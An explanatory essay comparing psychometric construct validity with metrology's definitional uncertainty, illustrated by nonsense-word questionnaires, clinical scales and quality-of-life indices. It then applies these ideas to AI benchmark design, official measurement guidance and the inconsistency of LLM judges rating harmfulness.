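A factor is a hypothetical variable that would explain why answers to different items are correlated, and the common variance is the variation the items share. The gavagai scores also correlated at 0.41 with scores on Dweck's original questionnaire and at 0.09 with the personality traits agreeableness and openness.

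Alpha is the most widely used estimate of reliability. In its standardised form, it depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation with one another, r:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Eight items with an average correlation of 0.75 have a standardized Cronbach's alpha of 6/6.25, or 0.96, whatever the items mean. Maul concluded that we should expect survey answers to produce good figures of this kind by default, so they are not evidence that a questionnaire measures an attribute.

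In *How to Measure Nothing*, Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017) doubted that the questionnaires measured nothing. Each participant may have given "gavagai" a private meaning, such as a personality trait, and answered every item accordingly. The items were also nearly interchangeable, so people would tend to answer them similarly. Rhemtulla and colleagues would have been more troubled if items picked at random from different questionnaires had produced equally good statistics. In their experience, researchers usually have to drop and reword items before the statistics look good.

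Arias et al. tested the idea of private meanings by repeating the first experiment with 610 people and asking them afterwards what they had taken "gavagai" to mean:

| Meaning given to "gavagai" | Share of participants | Reliability (alpha) | Correlation with the intelligence questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 12.6% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 17.9% | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Something else | 50.8% | 0.94 | 0.43 |
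| Nothing | 18.7% | 0.55 | 0.21 |

The correlation in the whole sample was 0.54, which describes none of these groups well. This looks a lot like definitional uncertainty. The word didn't specify an attribute, so most people supplied one, and the total mixes answers about different attributes.

Private meanings are a less plausible explanation for the scrambled Latin, since few people would bother to invent a meaning for every line. Arias et al. therefore asked another 548 people how well seven made-up adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. A single-factor model fitted the answers almost perfectly, and better than it fitted answers about seven real adjectives for extraversion. But a model that sorted people into three groups fitted the nonsense answers better still. About 51% gave varied, random-looking answers, 41% mostly chose the lowest rating, and 8% mostly chose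 the middle one. The made-up adjectives therefore measured, at most, how people fill in a questionnaire they can't understand.

The same participants also rated seven meaningful but unrelated statements, and their answers showed no common factor. So a set of items can do badly on the usual statistics, which counts against Maul's claim that good results are the default. But his experiments do show that these statistics cannot establish which attribute a questionnaire measures, or whether it measures one at all.

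Most of the commentators accepted that much. *Likert or Not, Survey (In)validation Requires Explicit Theories and True Grit* (2017) disputed Maul's demonstration but strongly agreed with his message. Torres Irribarra, in *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined?*, agreed that psychologists should define attributes more carefully, but thought that Maul had neglected what people use questionnaires for, such as holding schools to account. Maul reports in his reply that Kane was reluctant to demand theories of how an attribute causes people's answers, because causes are hard to establish. Maul answered that this is no reason to avoid stating one.

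In a note in his reply, Maul also calls definitional uncertainty an "upper bound" on the total uncertainty and therefore on the quality of the results. He is right that it limits the quality, but in JCGM's VIM3 it is the minimum total uncertainty. A detailed definition therefore makes a precise result possible, but a bad instrument can still make the result imprecise. If definitional uncertainty were a maximum, a detailed definition would guarantee a precise result.

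### Four scores

Metrologists and psychometricians would agree about some scores and disagree about others. The table gives four examples.

| Score | Definitional uncertainty | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats in a specified minute, from the pulse | Negligible | Well supported for most patients |
| A child's height, with no time of day specified | 2.3 mm | Well supported |
| Total on a depression questionnaire, as a measure of severity | Almost none for the total | Poorly supported |
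| How "gavagai" somebody is | Impossible to state | Unsupported |

Suppose a doctor wants to know how many times a patient's heart contracts between 9:00 and 9:01, and a nurse counts 62 pulses at the wrist. The definition leaves almost nothing open, except perhaps how to count a beat that falls on the boundary. The count is also good evidence about the heart, because each contraction normally produces one pulse. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), in *A Theory of Measurement*, cite the pulse as a case where a dependable regularity connects what we observe to what we want to know.

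In some patients with an irregular heartbeat, weak contractions don't produce a pulse at the wrist. A nurse taking the pulse might count 80 beats when the heart has contracted 100 times. A metrologist would call this a systematic error of −20 beats, and a psychometrician would say that the count doesn't support the usual interpretation for these patients. Both would blame the method and keep the definition of heart rate.

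The child's height is a different case because people are slightly taller in the morning than in the evening. Suppose a seven-year-old loses 8 mm over the day, and a clinic measures her with a standard uncertainty of 1 mm. If "her height" could mean her height at any time of day, and every value in the 8 mm range is equally likely, the definitional uncertainty is 4/√3, or 2.3 mm. The total standard uncertainty is 2.5 mm.

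A psychometrician would probably see no problem. Nobody doubts that the clinic is measuring height. If the heights of seven-year-olds have a standard deviation of 55 mm, the reliability is 55²/(55² + 2.5²), or 0.998.

That is fine for comparing her with other children, but not for checking whether she has grown since last month. A child of her age grows about 5 mm a month, and the difference between two measurements taken at unspecified times of day has a standard uncertainty of 3.6 mm. If the clinic always measures her at nine in the morning, the uncertainty falls to 1.4 mm.

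The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale has the opposite problem. It has 17 questions and a total score from 0 to 52. Bradburn and colleagues discuss an objection that the philosopher Jacob Stegenga raised to how the scale distributes points. Suicidality can contribute up to 4 points, insomnia up to 6 and fidgeting up to 4. A patient who has attempted suicide might therefore score the same on these symptoms as a restless patient who sleeps badly but has never considered suicide. A drug that reduced the insomnia score from 6 to 2 would improve the total as much as one that reduced the suicidality score from 4 to 0. A sedative might reduce the insomnia score that much without treating depression.

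If the measurand is the total score itself, it has almost no definitional uncertainty, because the scoring rule specifies how to calculate it. But if a company reports a lower total as less severe depression, a psychometrician would ask what supports inferring severity from the total. A metrologist could object that severity was the intended measurand and that nobody has defined it well. That objection would be right, but it wouldn't show whether sleep deserves more points than suicidality. Zero definitional uncertainty is only reassuring if the defined quantity is the one people care about, as the operational definition of the metal sheet's thickness also showed.

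Nobody can state a definitional uncertainty for "gavagai", not even a large one, because that would require a range of candidate attributes and a unit, and the word supplies neither. A psychometrician who followed the *Standards* would reject the questionnaire too, because no theory or evidence supports interpreting its scores as degrees of being gavagai. Rhemtulla and colleagues point out that Maul found no such evidence beyond the scale's reliability. But psychologists can publish a questionnaire without that support. Wolf writes in *Validity and Validation* that researchers usually present correlational statistics and rarely show that people understand the items as intended.

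### Why the verdicts differ

Definitional uncertainty has the same units as the measurand, so the clinic can compare its figure of 2.3 mm with the 5 mm the child should have grown, or combine it with the instrument's uncertainty. Validity has no unit, since it is a judgement about an interpretation. The same Hamilton total may be good evidence of how many symptoms a patient has but poor evidence of how severe the depression is. Psychometricians can sometimes estimate how much of the variance in a score is irrelevant, but an uncertainty budget can't include a judgement that an interpretation is poorly supported.

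The remedies also differ. Writing "at nine in the morning" on the clinic's form removes most of the definitional uncertainty without any research. Describing the Hamilton scale's scoring rule in more detail would not fix the scale, because researchers would still need a theory of how severe depression affects sleep, movement and suicidal thoughts, and evidence that the total score follows severity even when a drug affects sleep directly.

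A more detailed definition can even make a measurement less valid. Medical researchers often want to know whether a treatment improves patients' quality of life, which might include pain, mobility, anxiety and depression. Suppose a team defines quality of life as the distance a patient can walk in six minutes on a level corridor. This leaves very little definitional uncertainty. But a patient whose constant pain disappears, and who walks as far as before, would show no improvement. The definition has caused construct underrepresentation, because it leaves out pain, anxiety and depression.

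Psychiatrists accepted a similar trade-off when they defined mental disorders by lists of symptoms. Bradburn and colleagues note that the lists in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the main manual in North America, are supposed to help clinicians agree on a diagnosis. But the resulting categories are less useful for research, probably because they group people whose symptoms have different causes. If a diagnosis requires any five of nine symptoms, two patients with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. Two psychiatrists could agree on both diagnoses even though a drug that helps one patient might do nothing for the other.

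On Borsboom's causal account, validity also depends on whether the attribute exists. An eighteenth-century chemist could have defined a measurand as the mass of phlogiston in a pound of dry charcoal at the temperature of melting ice. This definition is about as detailed as many good ones, but phlogiston doesn't exist. Metrologists would say it has no mass to measure, but they would know this from chemistry, not from estimating a definitional uncertainty.

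Zhao (2021), in *Statistical Methods in the Social Sciences*, argues that a finding of validity shouldn't count as proof that an attribute exists in some robust sense. Zhao prefers Kane's argument-based approach because it can handle complicated measurement problems outside the laboratory without settling that question. This view may be more practical for an attribute like quality of life, which doctors can assess usefully without believing that it is a single thing inside the patient. But it makes a finding of validity weaker, and people who take "valid" to mean "real" will be misled.

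Some authors also include the consequences of using a score in validity, and definitional uncertainty does not cover those. Bradburn and colleagues describe a change in what counts as normal blood pressure. The American Heart Association had long treated readings below about 140/90 as normal, but in 2003 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute issued guidelines that lowered the limits to 120/80. A reading of 130/85 was normal by the old standard but not by the new one. Both standards are precise, and the change did not affect anyone's blood pressure or the uncertainty of the reading. Someone following Messick would also ask whether doctors started treating more people, and whether those people benefited.

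### When people disagree about the concept

The clinic can easily choose a time of day to measure the child's height because hardly anyone cares which time it is, and a doctor who prefers evening heights can subtract 8 mm. Choosing a definition of well-being is harder because people disagree about what makes a life go well, and no correction would turn one side's answer into the other's.

Bradburn and colleagues distinguish "pinpoint" concepts, which refer to one specific feature, from Ballung concepts, such as health, poverty and disability. The German word means a congestion, as in a crowded urban area without clear edges, and the philosopher Otto Neurath used it for most everyday concepts. The cases that fall under a Ballung concept resemble each other in various ways but need not share any one feature, and what belongs to the concept depends partly on its use.

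They describe three ways of representing such a concept. One is to pick out a precise part of it, as the walking test does with quality of life. Another is to report a table of indicators without combining them. The third is to combine the indicators into a single index.

An index needs weights, and people who disagree about the concept will often disagree about the weights. Suppose two treatments have these scores out of 100:

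| Treatment | Mobility | Pain relief | Index with equal weights | Index with 70% weight on pain relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 52 |
| B | 50 | 65 | 57.5 | 60.5 |

A is better when mobility and pain relief have equal weight, but B is better once pain relief gets more than about 55% of the weight. The ranking would depend on the weights even with perfect measurements of mobility and pain.

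If patients care about different things, there is no correct weight for pain relief, and a more detailed definition would only favor one group of patients. One could still treat the weight as missing detail and assume that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A's score then has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 11.5, and B's has a mean of 57.5 and a standard deviation of 4.3. Readers can see from these figures that the ranking isn't secure, but they could also take them to mean that there is a correct weight to discover.

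Definitions of harm have the same difficulty. Two people may agree about everything that happened when someone was insulted behind her back and still disagree about whether the insult harmed her. A rule that counts only effects she experiences would let graders score the case consistently. But someone who thinks people can be harmed without knowing it would say the graders are now consistently leaving out part of what harm is.

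Bradburn and colleagues say that when one country does better on some indicators of health and worse on others, there is often no fact about which population is healthier. A table of indicators can still support some comparisons, since a country that does better on every indicator is healthier by any reasonable weighting. When the results are mixed, they think it is a mistake to fault the measure for not ranking the countries, because the indeterminacy comes from the concept of health.

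They also warn against using a table in the same way for a pinpoint concept. If three methods of measuring a blood clot give different results, a table of those results describes our uncertainty about one correct value. In a table of health indicators, the differences may remain even if every number is exact. A single figure for uncertainty does not show which case applies.

An index can also mislead people about what has improved. In a large trial of intensive blood-sugar control for diabetes, a combined outcome fell by 12%. It included sudden death, heart attack and stroke, but most of the improvement came from fewer referrals for laser treatment of the retina. The number of patients who lost vision did not change significantly. Although the outcome was defined in detail, anyone who read the 12% as a reduction in heart attacks and strokes would have been badly wrong.

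Research may still settle some definitions that look contested. *Questioning Psychological Constructs* (2023) attributes much of the vagueness of psychological concepts to the complexity of what psychologists study. It recommends treating constructs as composites whose measurements will vary. On this view, forcing a sharp definition on each construct could scatter the field's findings among many narrow constructs. But Bradburn and colleagues point out that temperature started as a rough, open-ended concept, and scientists refined it along with their instruments and theories. A concept that is vague now may therefore be a pinpoint concept that nobody understands yet.

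These are hard to tell apart in advance, but one useful sign is whether the two sides would accept the same test as settling the matter. Early users of thermometers could agree that a scale was better if it fitted simple laws of heat. People who disagree about how much pain matters compared with mobility may have no such test in common.

### Does validity theory already cover definition?

A psychometrician could reply that none of this requires a separate concept. Construct underrepresentation already covers definitions that are too narrow, and the first step in Kane's approach is to state the proposed interpretation. If that interpretation is vague, the argument for it is incomplete.

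Psychometricians can quantify some definitional uncertainty. In 1963, Cronbach and colleagues proposed what is now called generalizability theory, in which a researcher specifies the conditions that a score should represent and estimates how much the score varies across them. For the child's height, the conditions would be times of day. A psychometrician who measured her at many random times and separated the effect of time from the instrument's errors would arrive at the metrologist's 2.3 mm.

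So the objection succeeds when people agree on the range of conditions and someone can sample from it. It is weaker when they disagree about the range. Sampling many possible weights for pain and mobility would show how much the index depends on them, but it wouldn't establish which weights a measure of quality of life should use.

According to Katz's *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2022), the foundational texts on validity and psychometrics also give test makers little guidance on defining what a test is meant to measure, apart from operational definitions. Katz argues that writing this definition independently of the test is both the first step in measurement and an ethical obligation to the people who take the test. The definition can be provisional, as long as researchers keep criticising and improving it.

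One tool Katz recommends, from psychometrics, is the analysis of differential item functioning, which occurs when a question is harder for one group than for another group with the same ability. Psychometricians normally look for it because it may make a test unfair, but Katz uses it to examine the definition of the attribute. Suppose some pupils find a reading question unusually hard because it depends on knowing a particular idiom. Statistics can help identify the question, but the test's makers still have to decide, as with fluent word recognition, whether knowing idioms is part of reading comprehension. If it is, the definition should mention it.

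Definitional uncertainty therefore seems worth keeping as a separate term, even for people who accept a broad theory of validity. When two well-being questionnaires disagree, "low validity" could mean that one of them is a poor measure or that their makers mean different things by well-being. Better evidence might fix the first problem, but to fix the second, the makers would have to say which meaning they intend, and some readers might reasonably reject that meaning.

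## Which framework have AI evaluators adopted, and why?

Two AI benchmarks can rank the same systems differently for the same reasons that two well-being questionnaires can disagree. AI evaluators have mostly turned to psychology and political science for help, so "construct validity" is now a familiar term in their work, while "definitional uncertainty" still seems rare.

### What fairness researchers borrowed

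*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which appeared at a computer science conference in 2021, was an early step. It argued that many of the harms people blamed on unfair software came from a mismatch between what the software was supposed to measure and what it did measure. For example, US healthcare providers used software to find the patients who most needed extra care, but it predicted how much each patient would cost. Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

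COMPAS, which estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. This definition leaves little room for interpretation, but the police arrest some innocent people and never catch some guilty ones. Computer scientists had usually tested such software by how well it predicted new data. The software could pass that test easily even if arrests were a poor measure of reoffending, because the new data recorded arrests too. Jacobs and Wallach recommended the checks that social scientists use, which cover reliability and seven aspects of construct validity.

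Jacobs and Wallach also came close to describing definitional uncertainty. They point out that even a person's height depends on whether hair and shoes count, and that sitting height may matter more than standing height for someone in a wheelchair. But their equation, like the classical theory of test scores, assumes a single true height, so someone has to decide whether shoes count before it applies. If nobody does, and the readings vary by several inches from day to day, Jacobs and Wallach would call the measurement unreliable, while a metrologist would say that the measurand was incompletely defined.

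Researchers had proposed competing mathematical definitions of fairness and debated them as if they were rival ways of measuring the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach thought the formulas expressed different ideas of what fairness is, so the debate was about values, and people affected by the software should be able to join it.

### Four levels, from a word to a number

Political scientists already had a scheme for keeping such debates apart from technical ones. Robert Adcock and David Collier proposed it in 2001, because they thought their colleagues paid too little attention to whether their numbers reflected the concepts they wrote about. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) extended it to AI, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, set it out in detail. It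 has four levels, which one could apply to the locked-car benchmark like this:

| Level | What it contains | Example for harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that people mean by the word | Helping criminals, endangering the user, insulting people, spreading falsehoods |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition, the features to look for and a rule for combining them | How many working steps an answer gives to somebody who intends a crime and has no training |
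| Measurement instrument | The procedures that produce the numbers | The rubric, the AI judge and the scoring code |
| Measurements | The results | A rating for each answer and a published percentage |

A metrologist would define the measurand when moving from the first level to the second. With the definition in the table, both graders of the locked-car answer picture a thief, so they no longer have a reason to disagree on that point. The definition doesn't yet include how many steps make an answer harmful. The evaluator who published 15% instead of 25% made that decision in the scoring code, by choosing a cut-off of 4.

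Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often make this jump from the first level to the third. Two widely used stereotyping benchmarks had only a general definition of a stereotype and left the rest to paid annotators, who could reasonably disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group counts. People who don't work in machine learning find it hard to challenge a choice like this when it is hidden in an instrument, but they can object to it if the definition is written down separately.

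Their example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might define it by a list of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, and count how often each one occurs. A colleague might notice that the list omits common slurs, or a disabled reader might object that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Both omissions are faults in the definition, whereas a bug in the program that leaves one pattern out of the total is a fault in the instrument.

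The scheme doesn't account for what a written definition leaves open. Wallach and colleagues suggest comparing two instruments that share a systematized concept, and they treat disagreement as a sign that something is wrong with an instrument. A metrologist would first check the definition. Our definition doesn't say whether "use a wedge" is a working step on its own, so two judges could apply it correctly and get different counts. Some AI researchers call this rating indeterminacy. Similarly, the supplier and the customer could get different measurements of the metal sheet even though they shared a definition and both had good micrometers.

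Wallach and colleagues chose the social sciences because the concepts in AI evaluation, like ideology or democracy, are abstract, disputed and bound up with society. This reason is good for harmfulness but weaker for another of their examples, how often a system reproduces passages from its training data. An evaluator has to decide whether a matching passage needs 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) or 50, and whether a translation counts. Those choices matter for copyright, so people may well argue over them. But they are closer to choosing a point on the metal sheet than to defining democracy, because once somebody has made them and has access to the training data, a program can do much of the counting.

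They also answer the objection that evaluators already check their instruments against labelled data. An abstract concept has no labels that everyone accepts (in metrologists' terms, no reference value), so agreement with one set of labels is only one narrow kind of evidence.

### Starting from the claim

An evaluator who follows the four levels starts with a concept and designs a test for it. In practice, someone has usually already published a test, and other people make claims based on its scores. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, therefore start from the claim. They ask whether it is about a criterion, which can be observed directly, or a construct, and how far that criterion or construct is from what the test measured. The larger the gap, the more evidence the claim needs.

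Here are three claims that somebody might base on the invented 15%:

| Claim | What it is about | Evidence it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| The judge would rate about 15% of the system's answers to similar prompts 4 or higher | The criterion that the test measured | That the prompts cover the relevant cases and the result holds in other settings |
| Users will report more bad answers from this system than from one that scored 5% | A different criterion | That scores on the benchmark predict users' reports |
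| The system is dangerous | A construct | That scores agree with other measures of danger and don't merely follow the length or tone of answers |

Salaudeen and colleagues work through a similar series for GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It runs from answering such questions to "general reasoning abilities", and a high score is much better evidence for the first than for the last. They set out the inferences between a score and its use, as Kane does. Unlike Messick, they don't treat every kind of validity as part of construct validity. They want a test that reliably predicts something useful to count as valid for that purpose, even if nobody can define what it measures.

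This is practical because nobody can build a new benchmark for every claim, and a flawed one may still support a modest claim. But the approach helps least with safety, where people most want to make claims about constructs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the approach to research on whether people could lose control of AI systems, but leaves out criterion validity because the constructs involved have no established gold standard to compare a test with.

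Calling something a criterion rather than a construct can also hide the definition it depends on. Salaudeen and colleagues give the frequency of harmful outputs as an example of something one can measure, and trustworthiness as a claim one might base on it. But counting harmful outputs requires first deciding what harm is. The first claim in the table avoids this problem only because it refers to the judge's ratings, not to harm.

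Salaudeen and colleagues recommend Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks for claims about constructs, but concede that nobody has yet worked one out for AI. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) also recommends these networks over both Borsboom's causal account and accounts based on inferences from scores. AI evaluators have thus adopted psychologists' disagreements along with their terms. Borsboom's objection that a collection of modest correlations is not a network of laws may also apply to AI evaluation.

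### Calls for an AI metrology

Others have asked for a metrology of AI, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, lists construct validity under metrology. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, Keller, Steed and Bergman present metrology as the source of rigorous methods and complain that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured. But the first open question on their list is construct validity, and they use Adcock and Collier's word when they ask how evaluators could "systematize" the concept of AI-driven productivity. In documents like these, "metrology" seems to mean careful measurement in general.

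Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, would use methods from metrology for hardware signals, such as the properties of circuits, and draw more on psychometrics for behaviour, such as whether a model schemes against its users. Perrier wants a common theory mainly so that results from different groups are comparable and engineers can use them in risk calculations. Those calculations need scales with known properties, so it is fair to criticise the practice of averaging ratings from 1 to 5.

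The division by layers seems less convincing. "The computing power used to train a model" describes hardware, but it is ambiguous until somebody decides whether failed training runs count. Reproducing 50 tokens of training data is behaviour, yet it is easy to define. How well people can define a property, and whether they agree on the definition, is probably a better guide than the layer it belongs to. Perrier also holds that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations we choose. Taken strictly, that is Bridgman's operationalism again, under which no benchmark could be wrong.

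*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) comes closer to using both ideas. It discusses whether a benchmark specifies the real-world quantity its scores are supposed to measure, and separately discusses how the benchmark's tasks relate to real-world harms. The first question is about what metrologists call the measurand.

Governments have their own reasons to turn to metrology institutes. The US government's AI Action Plan puts NIST in charge of developing the science of AI measurement, and Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has set up a Centre for AI Measurement. NPL says that basing AI assurance on metrology should give the country a competitive advantage. These are reasons to give the work to measurement experts, but they don't show that the GUM's methods suit harmfulness. The Centre's aims include methods for defining what is being measured (NPL, *Centre for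 AI Measurement official launch*). It was still deciding which problems to tackle first in September 2026, when it opened a call for evidence. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that someone choosing an AI system needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far those results apply elsewhere.

### What do the institutes treat as the measurand?

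Some researchers have applied the GUM and the VIM directly to machine learning, but they treat AI as part of the measuring instrument. *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning Assisted Measurements* cites the VIM's advice to make definitional uncertainty negligible. That advice is easier to follow when a model helps measure something like a voltage than when the model's own harmfulness is being measured.

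NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a report published in February 2026, gives the clearest official statement of a measurand for tests of AI systems themselves. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Evaluators often publish one percentage without saying which they mean.

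The same distinction applies to the invented harmfulness score. Suppose that 160 of the 200 prompts never lead to a harmful answer, 20 always do and 20 do half the time. The expected score is 30 out of 200, or 15%. If the measurand is the rate on these 200 prompts, only the 20 unpredictable ones add random variation, and the standard error is

√(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

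If the measurand is the rate across a larger pool of prompts, the standard error is the 2.5 points calculated earlier, because another sample would contain a different mix. Running every prompt ten times reduces these figures very differently:

| Measurand | Standard error, one run | Standard error, ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on these 200 prompts | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Rate across the larger pool | 2.5 points | 2.3 points |

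Two systems can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark while the evidence that they differ on similar questions remains weak. Naming these two measurands separately and giving each its own uncertainty is good metrological practice because it removes an ambiguity. But "similar questions" is vague, since it could mean other prompts by the same authors or whatever real users ask. The definitions of both measurands also treat the cut-off as given.

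The statistics NIST recommends are closer to psychometrics than to the GUM. They are generalized linear mixed models, of which Rasch's model is a simple case, and they estimate each system's underlying ability and each question's difficulty. NIST fitted them to results from 22 language models. On the hardest part of GPQA, the difficulty labels people had given the questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the language models. The labels may be wrong, or what is hard may differ between language models and people. Either way, the result is discouraging by Mislevy's test of understanding, which is to predict how hard a question will be from the question itself.

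Official guidance for everyday use says more about defining what is measured than about expressing the limits of that definition. NIST published a draft for comment in January 2026, described in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's document tells evaluators to define a "measurement construct" before they begin, say what they have excluded, justify their choice of tasks, and compare an AI judge's ratings with people's on a representative sample. It also asks for standard errors or intervals with the results, but it doesn't ask evaluators to estimate how much a score would change under another reasonable definition.

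The document defines a measurement construct inconsistently. The main text gives the example of a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions, which Salaudeen and colleagues would probably call a criterion. The glossary defines a construct as an abstract concept that can't be measured directly, such as mathematical reasoning. Evaluators will find it easy to be precise if they follow the main text, but will need much more evidence if they follow the glossary.

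The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. Its request for a "precise and operational definition" could add to that pressure, because an evaluator could satisfy the request by defining harmfulness as a rating of 4 or higher from a particular judge. The Network's further request for evidence that the benchmark is relevant to the real world therefore matters more.

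## Why do harmfulness scores change with the judge and the rubric?

If an evaluator defines harmfulness as a rating of 4 or higher from one particular AI judge, switching judges changes what they are measuring. Most evaluators try to avoid this by writing a rubric that any careful judge could apply, but in practice the scores still depend on the judge.

The possible causes are the same as for the two people who graded the locked-car answer, and each leaves a different sign:

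| Cause | What would reveal it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is inconsistent | The same judge rates the same answer differently on another run | Averaging several runs |
| The rubric permits several ratings | Careful raters who may mark every acceptable rating often mark more than one | A more specific rubric |
| The ratings follow something other than harm | The rating changes when someone edits the tone or length and leaves the content alone | A different judge or grading method |

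Both frameworks can account for an inconsistent judge, one as random error and the other as low reliability. The open rubric creates definitional uncertainty, while ratings that depend on tone contain construct-irrelevant variance.

The causes can overlap. A judge that gives the locked-car answer a 2 on one run and a 4 on the next may be interpreting the rubric differently each time. If so, its ratings should become more consistent once the rubric specifies who is asking.

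### Asking the same judge twice

Temperature is a setting that controls how much a language model's output varies between runs. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate the general quality of answers to 5,000 prompts. Each judge rated each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most common rating for an answer 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50% of the time.

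Judges are much more consistent at a temperature of 0. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had 11 judges decide which of two answers was safer. When they repeated the task, eight judges changed almost none of their decisions, and the other three changed between 3.1% and 5.7%.

Random inconsistency in the judge matters less for a benchmark's overall score than for a single answer. If the judge rated 40 of the 200 answers in the invented benchmark 4 or higher only half the time, this would add a standard error of 1.6 percentage points to the score, whereas moving the cut-off changed the score by ten percentage points.

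Girrbach and colleagues remove the randomness from a judge's ratings by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge would give an answer a 2 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, the score is always 2.8. These averages usually matched the preferences of people or GPT-4 at least as well as ordinary ratings did. But if the 2 and the 4 come from two different readings of the rubric, 2.8 isn't the correct score under either reading.

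A harder test is to change an answer's wording but keep its meaning. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had judges rate paraphrases and translations of AI-generated advice on matters such as credit, visas and hiring. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated an English answer safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, although the English answer had no warnings either. Not every change in rating is a mistake, because some of the paraphrases made the advice more emphatic or more cautious, which could reasonably affect how safe it is.

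### When more than one rating is correct

Evaluators give their judges different definitions of harmfulness. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), with some prompts the judge checks only whether an answer's content is unsafe, while with more recent ones it also checks whether the answer is relevant and useful. An answer that enthusiastically recommends stealing a car but gives instructions that don't work is harmful by the first definition and much less so by the second. The two scores have different measurands, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

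A single rubric can also support more than one rating of the same answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* and examine how it affects the usual method of choosing an AI judge. In that method, an evaluator has several people rate each answer, treats the majority rating as correct, and picks the judge that matches it most often. Raters normally have to select one option (forced choice). Guerdan and colleagues prefer to let them select every option they consider reasonable (a response set).

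Suppose that ten careful people decide whether the locked-car answer is harmful. Three picture a thief and accept only "yes", three picture a stranded owner and accept only "no", and four think the rubric supports both. If those four say "no" when they have to choose, the evaluator could summarize the ratings in four ways:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority of the forced choices | No |
| Shares of the forced choices | 30% yes, 70% no |
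| Options that at least half the raters accept | Yes and no |
| Share of raters who accept each option | 70% accept yes, 70% accept no |

Suppose one AI judge accepts both options but says "yes" when it has to choose, and a second accepts only "no". Only the second matches the majority, so it ranks higher under the usual method. But the first is closer to what people accept. The squared differences from the last row of the table add up to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 for the first judge and 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 for the second.

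Forced choices alone can't reveal this. Three votes for "yes" and seven for "no" could also come from three people who accept only "yes" and seven who accept only "no", in which case 30% of them would accept "yes" instead of 70%. Guerdan and colleagues write the relation as

observed choices = F × E × θ

where θ describes which sets of options people would accept after careful thought, E describes their slips, and F describes how they choose when several options seem right. Infinitely many combinations of F and θ fit the same observed choices.

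In simulations, forced choices had more effect on which judge came out best than slips did, even when the human raters made errors 30% of the time. This is probably because slips lower every judge's agreement with the raters by a similar amount, while a habit of saying "no" when forced to choose in doubtful cases favors the judges that share it.

### How validation picked the wrong judge

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), applied this to online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The raters could choose "very toxic" or "toxic", and the data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one option. Nobody had asked whether raters in the combined group would also have accepted "toxic", so Guerdan and colleagues tried several values for the probability that they would. They then compared five judges, including Claude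 Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o Mini and Mistral Small, by how often each would agree with people about which comments to suppress. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half the raters would accept that label.

| Assumed probability of also accepting "toxic" | Judge with the best majority agreement | Judge with the smallest squared error on response sets | Best available judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
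| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

At an assumed probability of 0.3, the usual method picks Claude Sonnet 3.5, which would make the same decision as the raters on 55% of comments. Mistral Small, the best judge, would do so on 84%. The paper reports this gap as a drop of about 34% relative to the best judge.

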